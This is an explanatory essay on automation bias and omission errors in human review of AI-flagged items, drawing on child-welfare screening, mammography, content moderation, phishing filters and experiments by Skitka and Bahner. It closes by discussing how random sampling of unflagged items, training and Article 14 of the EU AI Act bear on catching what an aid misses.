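A low score does less harm if somebody looks at the case anyway and has good information of their own. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) studies a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff decide which reports of neglect or abuse to investigate. From August 2016, a tool gave most reports a risk score from 1 to 20. If it scored the risk of a child being removed from home at 18 or more, staff needed a supervisor's approval to dismiss the report.

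The tool then displayed some wrong scores because of a fault, often a database query that returned zeros for a family's history. De-Arteaga and colleagues later recalculated what the scores should have been. Among reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15, staff investigated almost 60% of those that should have scored higher, and around 30% of the others.

Staff did just as well with the most serious cases. They investigated 71% of the reports that should have needed a supervisor's approval to dismiss, and the share was about the same whatever score the screen showed. Before the tool existed, they had investigated 58% of comparable reports. So the low scores don't seem to have made staff investigate serious cases less often than they would have with no score, which is the relevant comparison for omission errors.

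The correct score is only another estimate of risk, but the outcomes of the investigations support the staff's judgement. The agency offered services to more than half of the investigated families whose scores had been too low, compared with 15% of other investigated families in the same score range. There are no equivalent figures for families the staff decided not to investigate.

De-Arteaga and colleagues think it helped that staff heard the details of each call and could open the original records, which still had the correct history. The staff had also learned the job before the tool arrived. New employees might rely on the score more, and so might staff who saw only a summary built from the same faulty data. If the county had sent only high-scoring reports to a person, the staff's knowledge would not have helped with the low-scoring ones.

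The 2026 double-reading study also sent every case to a person. Second readers were more likely to overturn a wrong opinion from an AI than one from a colleague, but according to *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, this effect came mainly from correcting the AI's false alarms. It's less clear whether second readers were also more sceptical of the AI when it had missed a cancer. For AI and human first readers combined, they corrected 193 of 394 false alarms (49%) and caught 20 of 52 missed cancers (38%).

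Second readers found a smaller share of cancers when the AI read first (85.2%) than when a human did (90.7%). In 13 of the missed cases, the AI had marked the cancer and the second reader dismissed the mark, so those misses are not evidence that readers trusted the absence of a mark too much. If each group had half of the cancer readings, the AI-first group missed about 27 cancers, and the AI had left only about 14 of those unmarked. In the human-first group, about 18 cancers were missed by both readers.

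Those figures give no evidence that a missing AI mark was more harmful than a missing mark from a colleague. They also don't show that second readers were more sceptical of a missing AI mark, because that depends on how many cancers the AI missed, which the paper reports inconsistently. It gives the AI's own sensitivity as 83.6% in one place and 85.2% in another, but lists only eight of 95 cancers as missed by the AI, which would be a sensitivity of about 92%. Second readers caught about half of the AI's misses if its sensitivity was 83.6%, but hardly any if it was about 92%.

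### Posts that no reviewer sees

A large social network can't have a person look at every post, the way a hotline or screening programme can with every case. Facebook's human reviewers mostly see posts that its software or users have flagged, and nobody at the company looks at the great majority of the rest.

In 2021 Facebook reported that, of the hate speech it removed, its software had found about 97% before any user complained. That October, the Wall Street Journal reported an internal estimate that the company's automated systems removed posts accounting for 3–5% of the views of hate speech on the platform.

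Both figures could be right. The first is a share of the hate speech that Facebook removed, so it leaves out any post that neither the software nor a user had flagged. If the software found 97 posts and users reported three more, the figure would be 97% whether ten or 10,000 other hateful posts went unflagged.

### Why misses stay unknown

This problem, which medical researchers call *verification bias*, arises when a test's result influences who gets the follow-up that would show whether the test was right. If an organisation verifies only flagged items, every target it knows about is one the aid found, so the aid's measured hit rate is 100%.

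Usually a few misses come to light in other ways. If *h* is the true hit rate and *v* is the share of missed targets that somebody eventually discovers, then:

measured hit rate = *h* / (*h* + (1 − *h*) × *v*)

Suppose people discover one in ten of the targets an aid misses. An aid with a true hit rate of 95% will appear to catch 99.5%, and one with a true hit rate of 60% will appear to catch 94%. The second aid misses eight times as many targets as the first, but a manager could easily conclude from the measured rates that both are excellent.

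Breast screening is unusual because many missed cancers are diagnosed later. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading of mammograms* reports how often two versions of the software used in MASAI gave a cancer the top score. For cancers that radiologists had found at screening, the rate was 87.1% with the older version and 93.5% with the newer one. For interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screenings, the rates were 45.0% and 44.5%. The newer version roughly halved the misses among cancers that radiologists had found but did no better on those they had missed, so a test on only the first group would overstate the improvement.

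An aid's hit rate therefore depends on which cancers one counts. In a programme with the same mix as MASAI's control group (262 cancers found at screening and 93 interval cancers), including the interval cancers would lower the older version's hit rate from 87% to 76%.

Interval cancers are an imperfect count of misses, because some were not visible at screening or had not yet developed. In *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms*, radiologists reviewed the screening images of 46 interval cancers, knowing that each woman was later diagnosed. The software had given 19 of the 46 a low score (1 to 7). The radiologists classed 12 of those 19 as true negatives, so a second reader would have been very unlikely to find them.

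The number of known misses also depends on how thoroughly people look for them. *Real-world performance of a Food and Drug Administration–approved artificial intelligence tool for mammography* describes 18 cancers that screening had missed. Doctors found nine only because the women were at high risk and were having extra MRI scans. Without those scans, some of the nine might have gone unnoticed until after the study ended, and the screening would have looked more accurate.

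An aid can also decide who gets the extra test. *Can AI Risk Prediction Optimize the Use of Supplemental MRI in Breast Cancer Screening?* (Hall, 2026) reports on a trial among women with clear mammograms whom an AI had rated as high risk. The rate of "early detection failure" among those who had an MRI scan was less than a fifth of the rate among those who didn't. This looks like a very good use of the scans, but the result doesn't show how many cancers were missed in women the AI rated as low risk, who didn't qualify for a scan.

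A reviewer who investigates a flagged item finds out whether the flag was right, but she doesn't find out about the targets the aid missed, because they never reach her. If developers retrain the aid only on verified cases, it may not improve, since most of the targets in those cases will be ones it could already find.

### Random samples of unflagged items

An organisation can estimate how many targets the aid misses by examining a random sample of unflagged items as thoroughly as if the aid had flagged them. The sample has to be random because reviewers who pick odd-looking items will find more targets but won't know how many are among the rest.

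When lawyers use software to help find documents that they must hand over to the other side, they have a person read a random sample of the documents the software set aside as irrelevant. This is called an *elusion test*, after the relevant documents that eluded the search.

A low rate of misses in the sample doesn't guarantee a high hit rate. Suppose software sets aside 80,000 documents, and 1% of a sample of them is relevant. That implies the software missed about 800 relevant documents. If it found 9,000 others, its hit rate is about 92%. If it found only 1,000, its hit rate is about 56%.

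The US Internal Revenue Service mainly audits tax returns that look suspicious, but its National Research Program also audits a random sample. The results help the agency estimate how much tax people fail to report and improve the formula that selects returns for ordinary audits. The estimates include an allowance for income that the auditors miss.

Facebook estimates the "prevalence" of hate speech by having people label a random sample of content views. Responding to the reports in October 2021, it said that about five in every 10,000 views were of hate speech, and that the figure had fallen by almost half over the previous three quarters. Sampling views gives more weight to posts that many people see, which suits a measure of exposure. But a low prevalence doesn't prove a high hit rate, because hate speech could be rare on the platform even if the software caught very little of it.

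The main difficulty is the size of the sample. In the earlier mail example, five of the 9,855 unflagged messages were malicious, or about one in 1,971. If *r* is the share of targets among unflagged items in a large stream, the chance that a random sample of *n* items contains none is:

(1 − *r*)ⁿ

A sample of 600 therefore has about a 74% chance of containing no malicious messages. A manager who saw that result might conclude that the filter missed nothing, even though a sample of that size would usually contain no malicious messages despite the filter's misses.

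Finding no malicious messages in a sample of unflagged ones still limits how bad the filter could be. The table gives the highest rate of misses that would leave a 5% chance of finding none. The last column combines this rate with the 95 malicious messages the filter caught.

| Messages sampled | Chance of finding none when 5 in 9,855 are malicious | If none found, upper limit on misses per 9,855 | Lowest hit rate consistent with that limit |
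|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 74% | 49 | 66% |
| 2,000 | 36% | 15 | 87% |
| 5,900 | 5% | 5 | 95% |

A 95% chance of finding at least one malicious message would require checking about 5,900 messages. (If the 9,855 messages were the whole population and not part of a larger stream, about 4,400 would be enough.) Estimating the rate of misses with a standard error of about 10% of the estimate would require a sample containing about 100 malicious messages, which means checking roughly 197,000 messages.

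These numbers hold only if reviewers recognise every target in the sample. If they recognise only half, they must read about 11,800 messages to have the same chance of finding one. Reviewers who go through thousands of harmless items may well do worse than usual, because people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare.

In the PRAIM study, radiologists found 45 cancers among 262,055 examinations that the software had classified as normal, or one in about 5,800. A hospital that read only a random 600 of such examinations would find no cancer about 90% of the time, even if its readers were as good as the two radiologists in the study. It would need to read about 17,400 for a 95% chance of finding at least one.

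Organisations can reduce the work by sampling more heavily from the types of item where misses are more likely, then weighting the results to correct for the uneven sampling. In the mail example, about one in 62 unflagged requests to change a supplier's bank details was malicious. A random sample of about 185 of those requests has a 95% chance of containing at least one malicious request, whereas a sample from the whole stream would need 5,900 messages to have the same chance.

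## What has been tried to make people check unflagged items

In the second study of her NASA report, Skitka tested whether instructions, reminders or a second person looking would get people to check what an aid had not flagged. These measures are easy to introduce, but none significantly reduced omission errors.

### Training, a "Verify" prompt and a co-pilot

Skitka used the flight simulation from her first study, shortened from eight flights to four. The 144 students formed 96 crews, 48 of one person and 48 of two. In a pair, the pilot steered and pressed all the buttons. The co-pilot helped watch the map and gauges while working through 75 multiplication problems, which stood in for a real co-pilot's other duties. As before, the aid failed to announce six events and gave six wrong instructions, and Skitka warned everyone that it could make both kinds of error.

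She trained the crews in one of three ways. She told some that they *could* check the aid's instructions against the map and gauges, and others that they *must*. She told the rest that they must check too, and also explained omission and commission errors and how to avoid them by watching the instruments even when the aid was silent. For half of the crews, the word "Verify" appeared with every instruction.

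Crews whose training explained the errors followed an average of 2.59 of the six wrong instructions, compared with 3.84 for crews who could check and 3.31 for crews who had to check. Neither the "Verify" prompt nor having a co-pilot made a significant difference.

Crews missed an average of 1.85 of the six unannounced events (31%), and neither the training, the prompt nor the co-pilot changed this significantly. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick report in the journal version of the study that training reduced commission errors but not omission errors. The study had no unaided group, so we can't tell how many of the misses the aid caused. In Skitka's first study, though, students without an aid missed only 3% of such events.

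The NASA report also gives 51% as the share of participants who made at least one omission error. Given the report's mean and standard deviation, that would be possible only if everyone who missed any events missed the same number, about 3.6, so the true share was probably higher.

The training may still have had a small effect on omission errors. Each kind of training had 32 crews, and crews varied a lot, so a difference of less than about 0.9 events could easily have gone undetected. A reduction as large as the one in commission errors (1.25) would probably have shown up.

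The "Verify" prompt failed because it appeared only when the aid gave an instruction, and omission errors happen when the aid gives none. At best, the prompt could have made students more suspicious of the aid in general. It could also have done harm by making them spend more time on the aid's instructions and less on everything else.

A designer also cannot move the prompt to the events the aid misses, because an aid that could detect those events would flag them. The only alternative is a reminder that appears whether or not the aid has found anything. In the earlier mail example, "check the sender" would appear on all 9,855 unflagged messages, only five of them malicious, and the clerk would soon stop reading the reminder.

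Instructing people to verify has the same weakness, since it applies only to the aid's messages. Explaining omission errors avoids this weakness, but Skitka's students still missed as many events. When the aid gives a wrong instruction, a person has a cue for when to check and which gauge to look at. A student watching for silent failures has no such cue and must stay alert for the whole flight while also operating a joystick.

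It is more surprising that adding a co-pilot did not help. If two students each miss 31% of the unannounced events independently, both will miss only about 10%, or 0.6 of the six. Skitka had enough crews to detect a drop of that size. The co-pilots were busy with arithmetic, and people often make less effort when they share a task. Both students may also have felt reassured when the aid gave no alert, so neither was looking. A hospital that adds a second reader to catch what an aid and the first reader missed faces the same problem if both readers see the aid's output.

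### Accountability

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had more success in another experiment, *Accountability and automation bias* (2000). Students who had to account for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions showed less automation bias, which in this study covers both omission and commission errors. The researchers attributed the omission errors to reduced vigilance, and the commission errors partly to a belief that the aid's judgement was better.

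Mosier and colleagues found that holding airline pilots accountable had no significant effect, although pilots who already felt accountable checked more and made fewer errors. Professional pilots may take responsibility for a flight whatever an experimenter tells them. Students in a laboratory have much less at stake, so being held accountable can change their behaviour more.

A later experiment also found a benefit from accountability. In *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance*, 52 students did a simulated combat search with an aid that was 60% or 80% reliable. Students who were not accountable made more errors with the less reliable aid, but accountable students did not. The figures combine different kinds of error, so they don't show whether accountability reduced missed items in particular.

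At work, it is hard to hold people accountable for missed targets because so many misses are never discovered. If the accounts clerk reports a genuine invoice as malicious, the supplier will complain within days, but if she lets a malicious message through, her employer may find out months later or not at all. If her employer holds her accountable for the errors it knows about, she has a good reason to avoid false reports and may want stronger evidence before she reports an unflagged message. Checking a random sample of unflagged items would reveal more of her misses.

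### Practice with an aid that fails

The most encouraging result on omission errors comes from *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, 2008). The study used an earlier version of Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch's life-support simulation, in which students could open readings to find faults the aid had not announced.

All the students learned during training that the aid could fail and that they should cross-check the system. In practice, the aid then announced all ten faults for half of the students but missed two of the ten for the rest. The second group had to record every fault they noticed, and the experimenter told them how well they had done after each 20-minute unit, so they could not overlook the faults the aid had missed.

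Everyone then worked with the aid for 100 minutes. It announced the first nine faults correctly, missed the tenth and the thirteenth, and gave a wrong diagnosis for the fourteenth.

| | Warning only | Warning and practice with misses |
|---|---|---|
| Readings opened per minute shortly before a fault | 14.4 | 19.1 |
| Students who missed the first unannounced fault | 80% | 18.2% |
| Students who missed the second unannounced fault | 22.2% | 18.2% |

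The experiment was small. Bahner and colleagues analysed data from 23 students, but the percentages for the first unannounced fault correspond to 8 of 10 students and 2 of 11, which leaves out two. Even so, a difference this large is unlikely to be due to chance.

The warned students did much better at the second unannounced fault, which suggests that one real miss taught them what the others had learned during practice. The other group didn't improve, as it should have if the second fault were simply easier. Manzey and colleagues likewise found that seeing an aid fail affected people more strongly than a record of good performance.

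The practice helped students only with the kind of failure they had practised. At the end, about three-quarters of the students accepted the wrong diagnosis, with almost no difference between the groups. The same laboratory had already run the reverse experiment, in which students practised with an aid that gave wrong diagnoses. Those students then checked the aid's diagnoses more thoroughly, but they didn't look at the system more often when it gave no alert.

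This matches Meyer's distinction between compliance and reliance, and it matters for training. Many training exercises show staff an aid's false alarms, which are easy to collect. These exercises may teach people to question alerts, but there is little reason to expect them to change how people treat unflagged items. To change that, an exercise has to include targets the aid misses, and someone has to show trainees which of those targets they missed too.

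*Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, which Manzey co-wrote two years later, concludes that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias. This is true in that two of the 11 students who had practice still missed each unannounced fault. But it is a poor reason to skip the practice, because the students without it did much worse on the first fault.

A more serious question is how long the effect lasts. The students practiced and were tested on the same day. In the earlier mail example, weeks would pass between the unflagged malicious messages the clerk received, and perhaps nobody would ever tell her about them. She would have to keep checking through long periods when it seemed pointless.

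The practice also creates extra work. The students who had seen misses opened about a third more readings per minute, on a task where opening readings was the only way to find a fault the aid had not announced. Their aid missed a fifth of the practice faults, and people who practise with such an aid may check a far more reliable one more often than is worthwhile.

### Telling people how the aid fails

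The students Bahner warned knew that the aid could fail, as did those in Skitka's experiments and in the prescribing experiment by Lyell and colleagues. They still missed many unflagged targets, so a general warning evidently isn't enough.

Forceful warnings may work better than mild ones. In *Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection*, Melina Kunar and Derrick Watson told people about the benefits or drawbacks of detection software before they searched mammograms. This made no difference in the first experiment. In the second, a more forceful warning and instructions reduced over-reliance on the software, and they did so again in a third experiment, where cancers were rarer. Kunar and Watson count both the extra missed cancers and the extra false alarms that follow wrong output as over-reliance, so the reduction doesn't necessarily mean that people found more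 of the unmarked cancers.

Telling users which targets an aid tends to miss would probably help. If the clerk knows that the filter can't verify new bank details, she can phone the supplier about each of those requests and still open the rest of her mail at the usual speed. A general warning that the filter may miss some malicious messages is less useful because it applies equally to every unflagged message, and she can't examine all of them closely.

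### Judging before seeing the aid's output

If people search less because they have seen that the aid found nothing, an obvious solution is to make them decide before they see its output. A mammogram reader, for example, would record a provisional opinion before the software showed its marks.

Alberdi and colleagues use this remedy as an example of how blocking one cause of omission errors can leave another untouched or make it worse. Recording an opinion takes time, and time pressure can lead people to cut a search short. Radiologists in the German PRAIM study spent a median of 16 seconds on an examination that the software had tagged as normal. If recording an opinion took five seconds, they would have to work nearly a third longer or look at each image for less time.

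The step may also address the wrong problem. A rule that makes a reader search properly will not help her find more cancers if she already searches the whole image but demands stronger evidence when there is no mark. She can also follow the rule and still wait for the software, by entering "no recall" for a borderline case and planning to change it if a mark appears. Her first opinion then differs from the one she would have given without the software.

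In *Who Goes First?* (2022), Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues had 19 veterinary radiologists read X-rays with an AI tool, either seeing its findings from the start or giving provisional findings first. Those who gave their own findings first agreed with the AI less often, whether it was right or wrong. They also took no longer, which is some evidence against the worry about time pressure, at least when nobody is hurrying the readers.

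Agreeing less with the AI helps only when the AI is wrong. If the tool is usually right, answering first could easily cause more errors than it prevents. The radiologists who answered first were also less likely to ask for a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with the AI, and they found its advice less useful. Committing to an answer may have made them more attached to it. Agreement is also a broader measure than omission errors, so it doesn't show how many abnormalities the radiologists found that the AI had missed.

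Answering before seeing the aid's output doesn't fully protect people from its errors either. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, wrong feedback made people less accurate even though they had already interpreted the X-ray. An organisation can limit this with a rule that people may use the aid to add suspicions but not to remove them, as in the British breast-screening study. This rule produces more false alarms, because people can no longer dismiss a doubtful case when the aid doesn't flag it, even where the missing flag is good evidence that nothing is wrong.

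These methods make sense only where people would examine every item anyway, as in cancer screening. A clerk who had to judge 10,000 messages before seeing which ones the filter had flagged would gain very little from the filter.

### Graded output in place of yes or no

Most aids calculate a score for each item and raise an alert only if the score is above a cut-off, so an item just below the cut-off looks the same as one that scored almost zero. Showing people the score, or a few levels of risk, lets them concentrate on the unflagged items most likely to be targets.

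The potential saving is large. Suppose the filter in the mail example labels 500 of the 9,855 unflagged messages "borderline", including four of the five malicious ones. As before, a check costs 40 cents, has a 50% chance of exposing a malicious message, and avoids a loss of $2,000 if it does.

| | Cost of checks | Malicious messages caught on average | Loss avoided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check all unflagged messages | $3,942 | 2.5 | $5,000 |
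| Check only borderline messages | $200 | 2 | $4,000 |

With the labels, the company gives up half a caught message on average and saves more than $3,700 in checking.

The invented figures assume that most of the messages the filter gets wrong have borderline scores, but some will not. A request from a supplier's hijacked account comes from the right address and refers to a real order. It may therefore get one of the lowest scores of the day, and a clerk who checks only borderline messages will never look at it.

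Experiments with graded alarms, which indicate how likely a problem is, have mostly measured how people respond to the alarms. In *Supporting Attention Allocation in Multitask Environments* (2014), Rebecca Wiczorek and Dietrich Manzey compared a graded alarm with a simple one. People trusted the graded alarm more, followed its alarms more often, and did better at both the alarm task and a simultaneous second task. Spending less effort on doubtful alarms could free people to check items with no alarm, but they won't necessarily do so.

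A graded scale can also reassure the clerk about messages that a simple alarm would leave unmarked. She sees "low risk" instead of nothing, and may well find that more convincing. *The message matters* gives some reason for concern. In that experiment, the software displayed a message beside the mammogram instead of marking a spot on it. Some people saw a message only when the software suspected cancer, while others saw one with every mammogram, saying whether cancer was present or absent. People missed fewer cancers when the message was definite and appeared only as an alert, but they still relied too much on the software in either case.

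A compromise would be to label the borderline items and leave the low-scoring ones unmarked. In the MASAI trial, radiologists could see every score, including low ones. But the scores also determined who got a second reading, so the trial can't show how seeing a low score affected a radiologist's search.

### Inserted test targets

People who rarely find a target among unflagged items have little incentive to keep looking. Airports use *threat image projection* to address the same problem in baggage screening. Software occasionally adds a picture of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray image of a passenger's bag. The screener finds out at once whether she caught it, and the airport gets a record of her hit rate.

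In *Low target prevalence is a stubborn source of errors in visual search tasks* (2007), Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues tried to stop people from missing rare targets. Several of their attempts failed, but they succeeded when they interrupted the search with short bursts in which targets were common and people received full feedback. People then kept a better response threshold when targets became rare again and the feedback stopped. The participants searched without an aid, so the experiment is evidence about rarity and not about the effect of a missing alert.

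Testing how people treat unflagged items requires targets that the aid doesn't flag, like the test emails in the NIST phishing exercises. The feedback also needs careful design, because the training in *Phishing in Organizations* made employees more susceptible to attacks.

Tests can also measure how often people miss unflagged attacks, which is hard to measure from real attacks because they are so rare. Suppose the clerk's employer adds one harmless test message to every 200 unflagged messages. At 50 messages a day, she gets a test every four working days, or about 55 a year, compared with perhaps six real attacks. If she misses 30% of the tests, a year of them is enough to estimate her miss rate to within about 12 percentage points. However, the estimate applies only to attacks like the tests, and the test writers may not think of the attacks that fool the filter.

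How much the tests help depends on why she was missing malicious messages. If she had stopped looking, they give her a reason to start again. If she was still looking but had raised her threshold for reporting by the right amount, they will make it too low. The tests make malicious-looking messages about 11 times as common. If she treated a test as seriously as a real attack and adjusted her threshold to match, then with the unequal payoffs used earlier, she would report 76% of the malicious messages instead of 31%, but also nearly 10% of the genuine ones instead of 0.6%.

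In a batch of 9,855 unflagged messages, that means catching about two more real attacks and making roughly 900 more false reports. If catching an attack is worth 100 false reports, the company would be worse off. Airports accept a similar exchange because a bomb on an aircraft is so much worse than a delay to search a bag.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Among other things, overseers must be able to remain aware of a possible tendency towards "automatically relying or over-relying on the output" of the system, which the Act calls automation bias. High-risk systems include many used in hiring and medicine, but an ordinary spam filter would not normally count.

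The duty does not apply yet. It was due to start on 2 August 2026, but the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that amendments in effect since 27 July 2026 postponed the Act's high-risk duties. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems classed as high-risk because of their use, such as hiring tools, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as many medical devices.

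The absence of an alert arguably counts as "output" under the Act. The Act doesn't define the word separately, but its definition of an AI system gives predictions, recommendations and decisions as examples of what such a system generates. Software that scores a mammogram and leaves it unmarked has in effect predicted that it shows nothing suspicious, so a radiologist who relies on the missing mark is relying on output. This reading also fits the term "automation bias", which researchers have applied to both omission and commission errors from the start.

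The argument is weaker for an item the software never processed. If a scan fails and the screen stays blank, the system has predicted nothing, so there is no output to rely on. Another part of Article 14 fits that case better because it does not depend on the word "output". It requires that people be able to understand the system's limitations and monitor its operation, including for malfunctions. A provider could meet this requirement with a status signal that shows which items the software has examined.

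Even on the broad reading, the duty concerns awareness. Skitka's third kind of training made students aware of both kinds of error but reduced only commission errors. A provider who adds a paragraph on automation bias to the manual may satisfy the wording without changing how often people check unflagged items. The Act separately requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence and training. On the evidence from Bahner and colleagues, that training should include practice with a system that misses things.

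Article 14's most specific rule applies only to alerts. When a system identifies a person remotely from biometric data, such as a face in a crowd, at least two competent people must separately confirm the match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border authorities. This protects people from wrongful identification, but nobody has to check the faces the system did not match. Article 14 does not require anyone to review a sample of unflagged items in other high-risk systems either.
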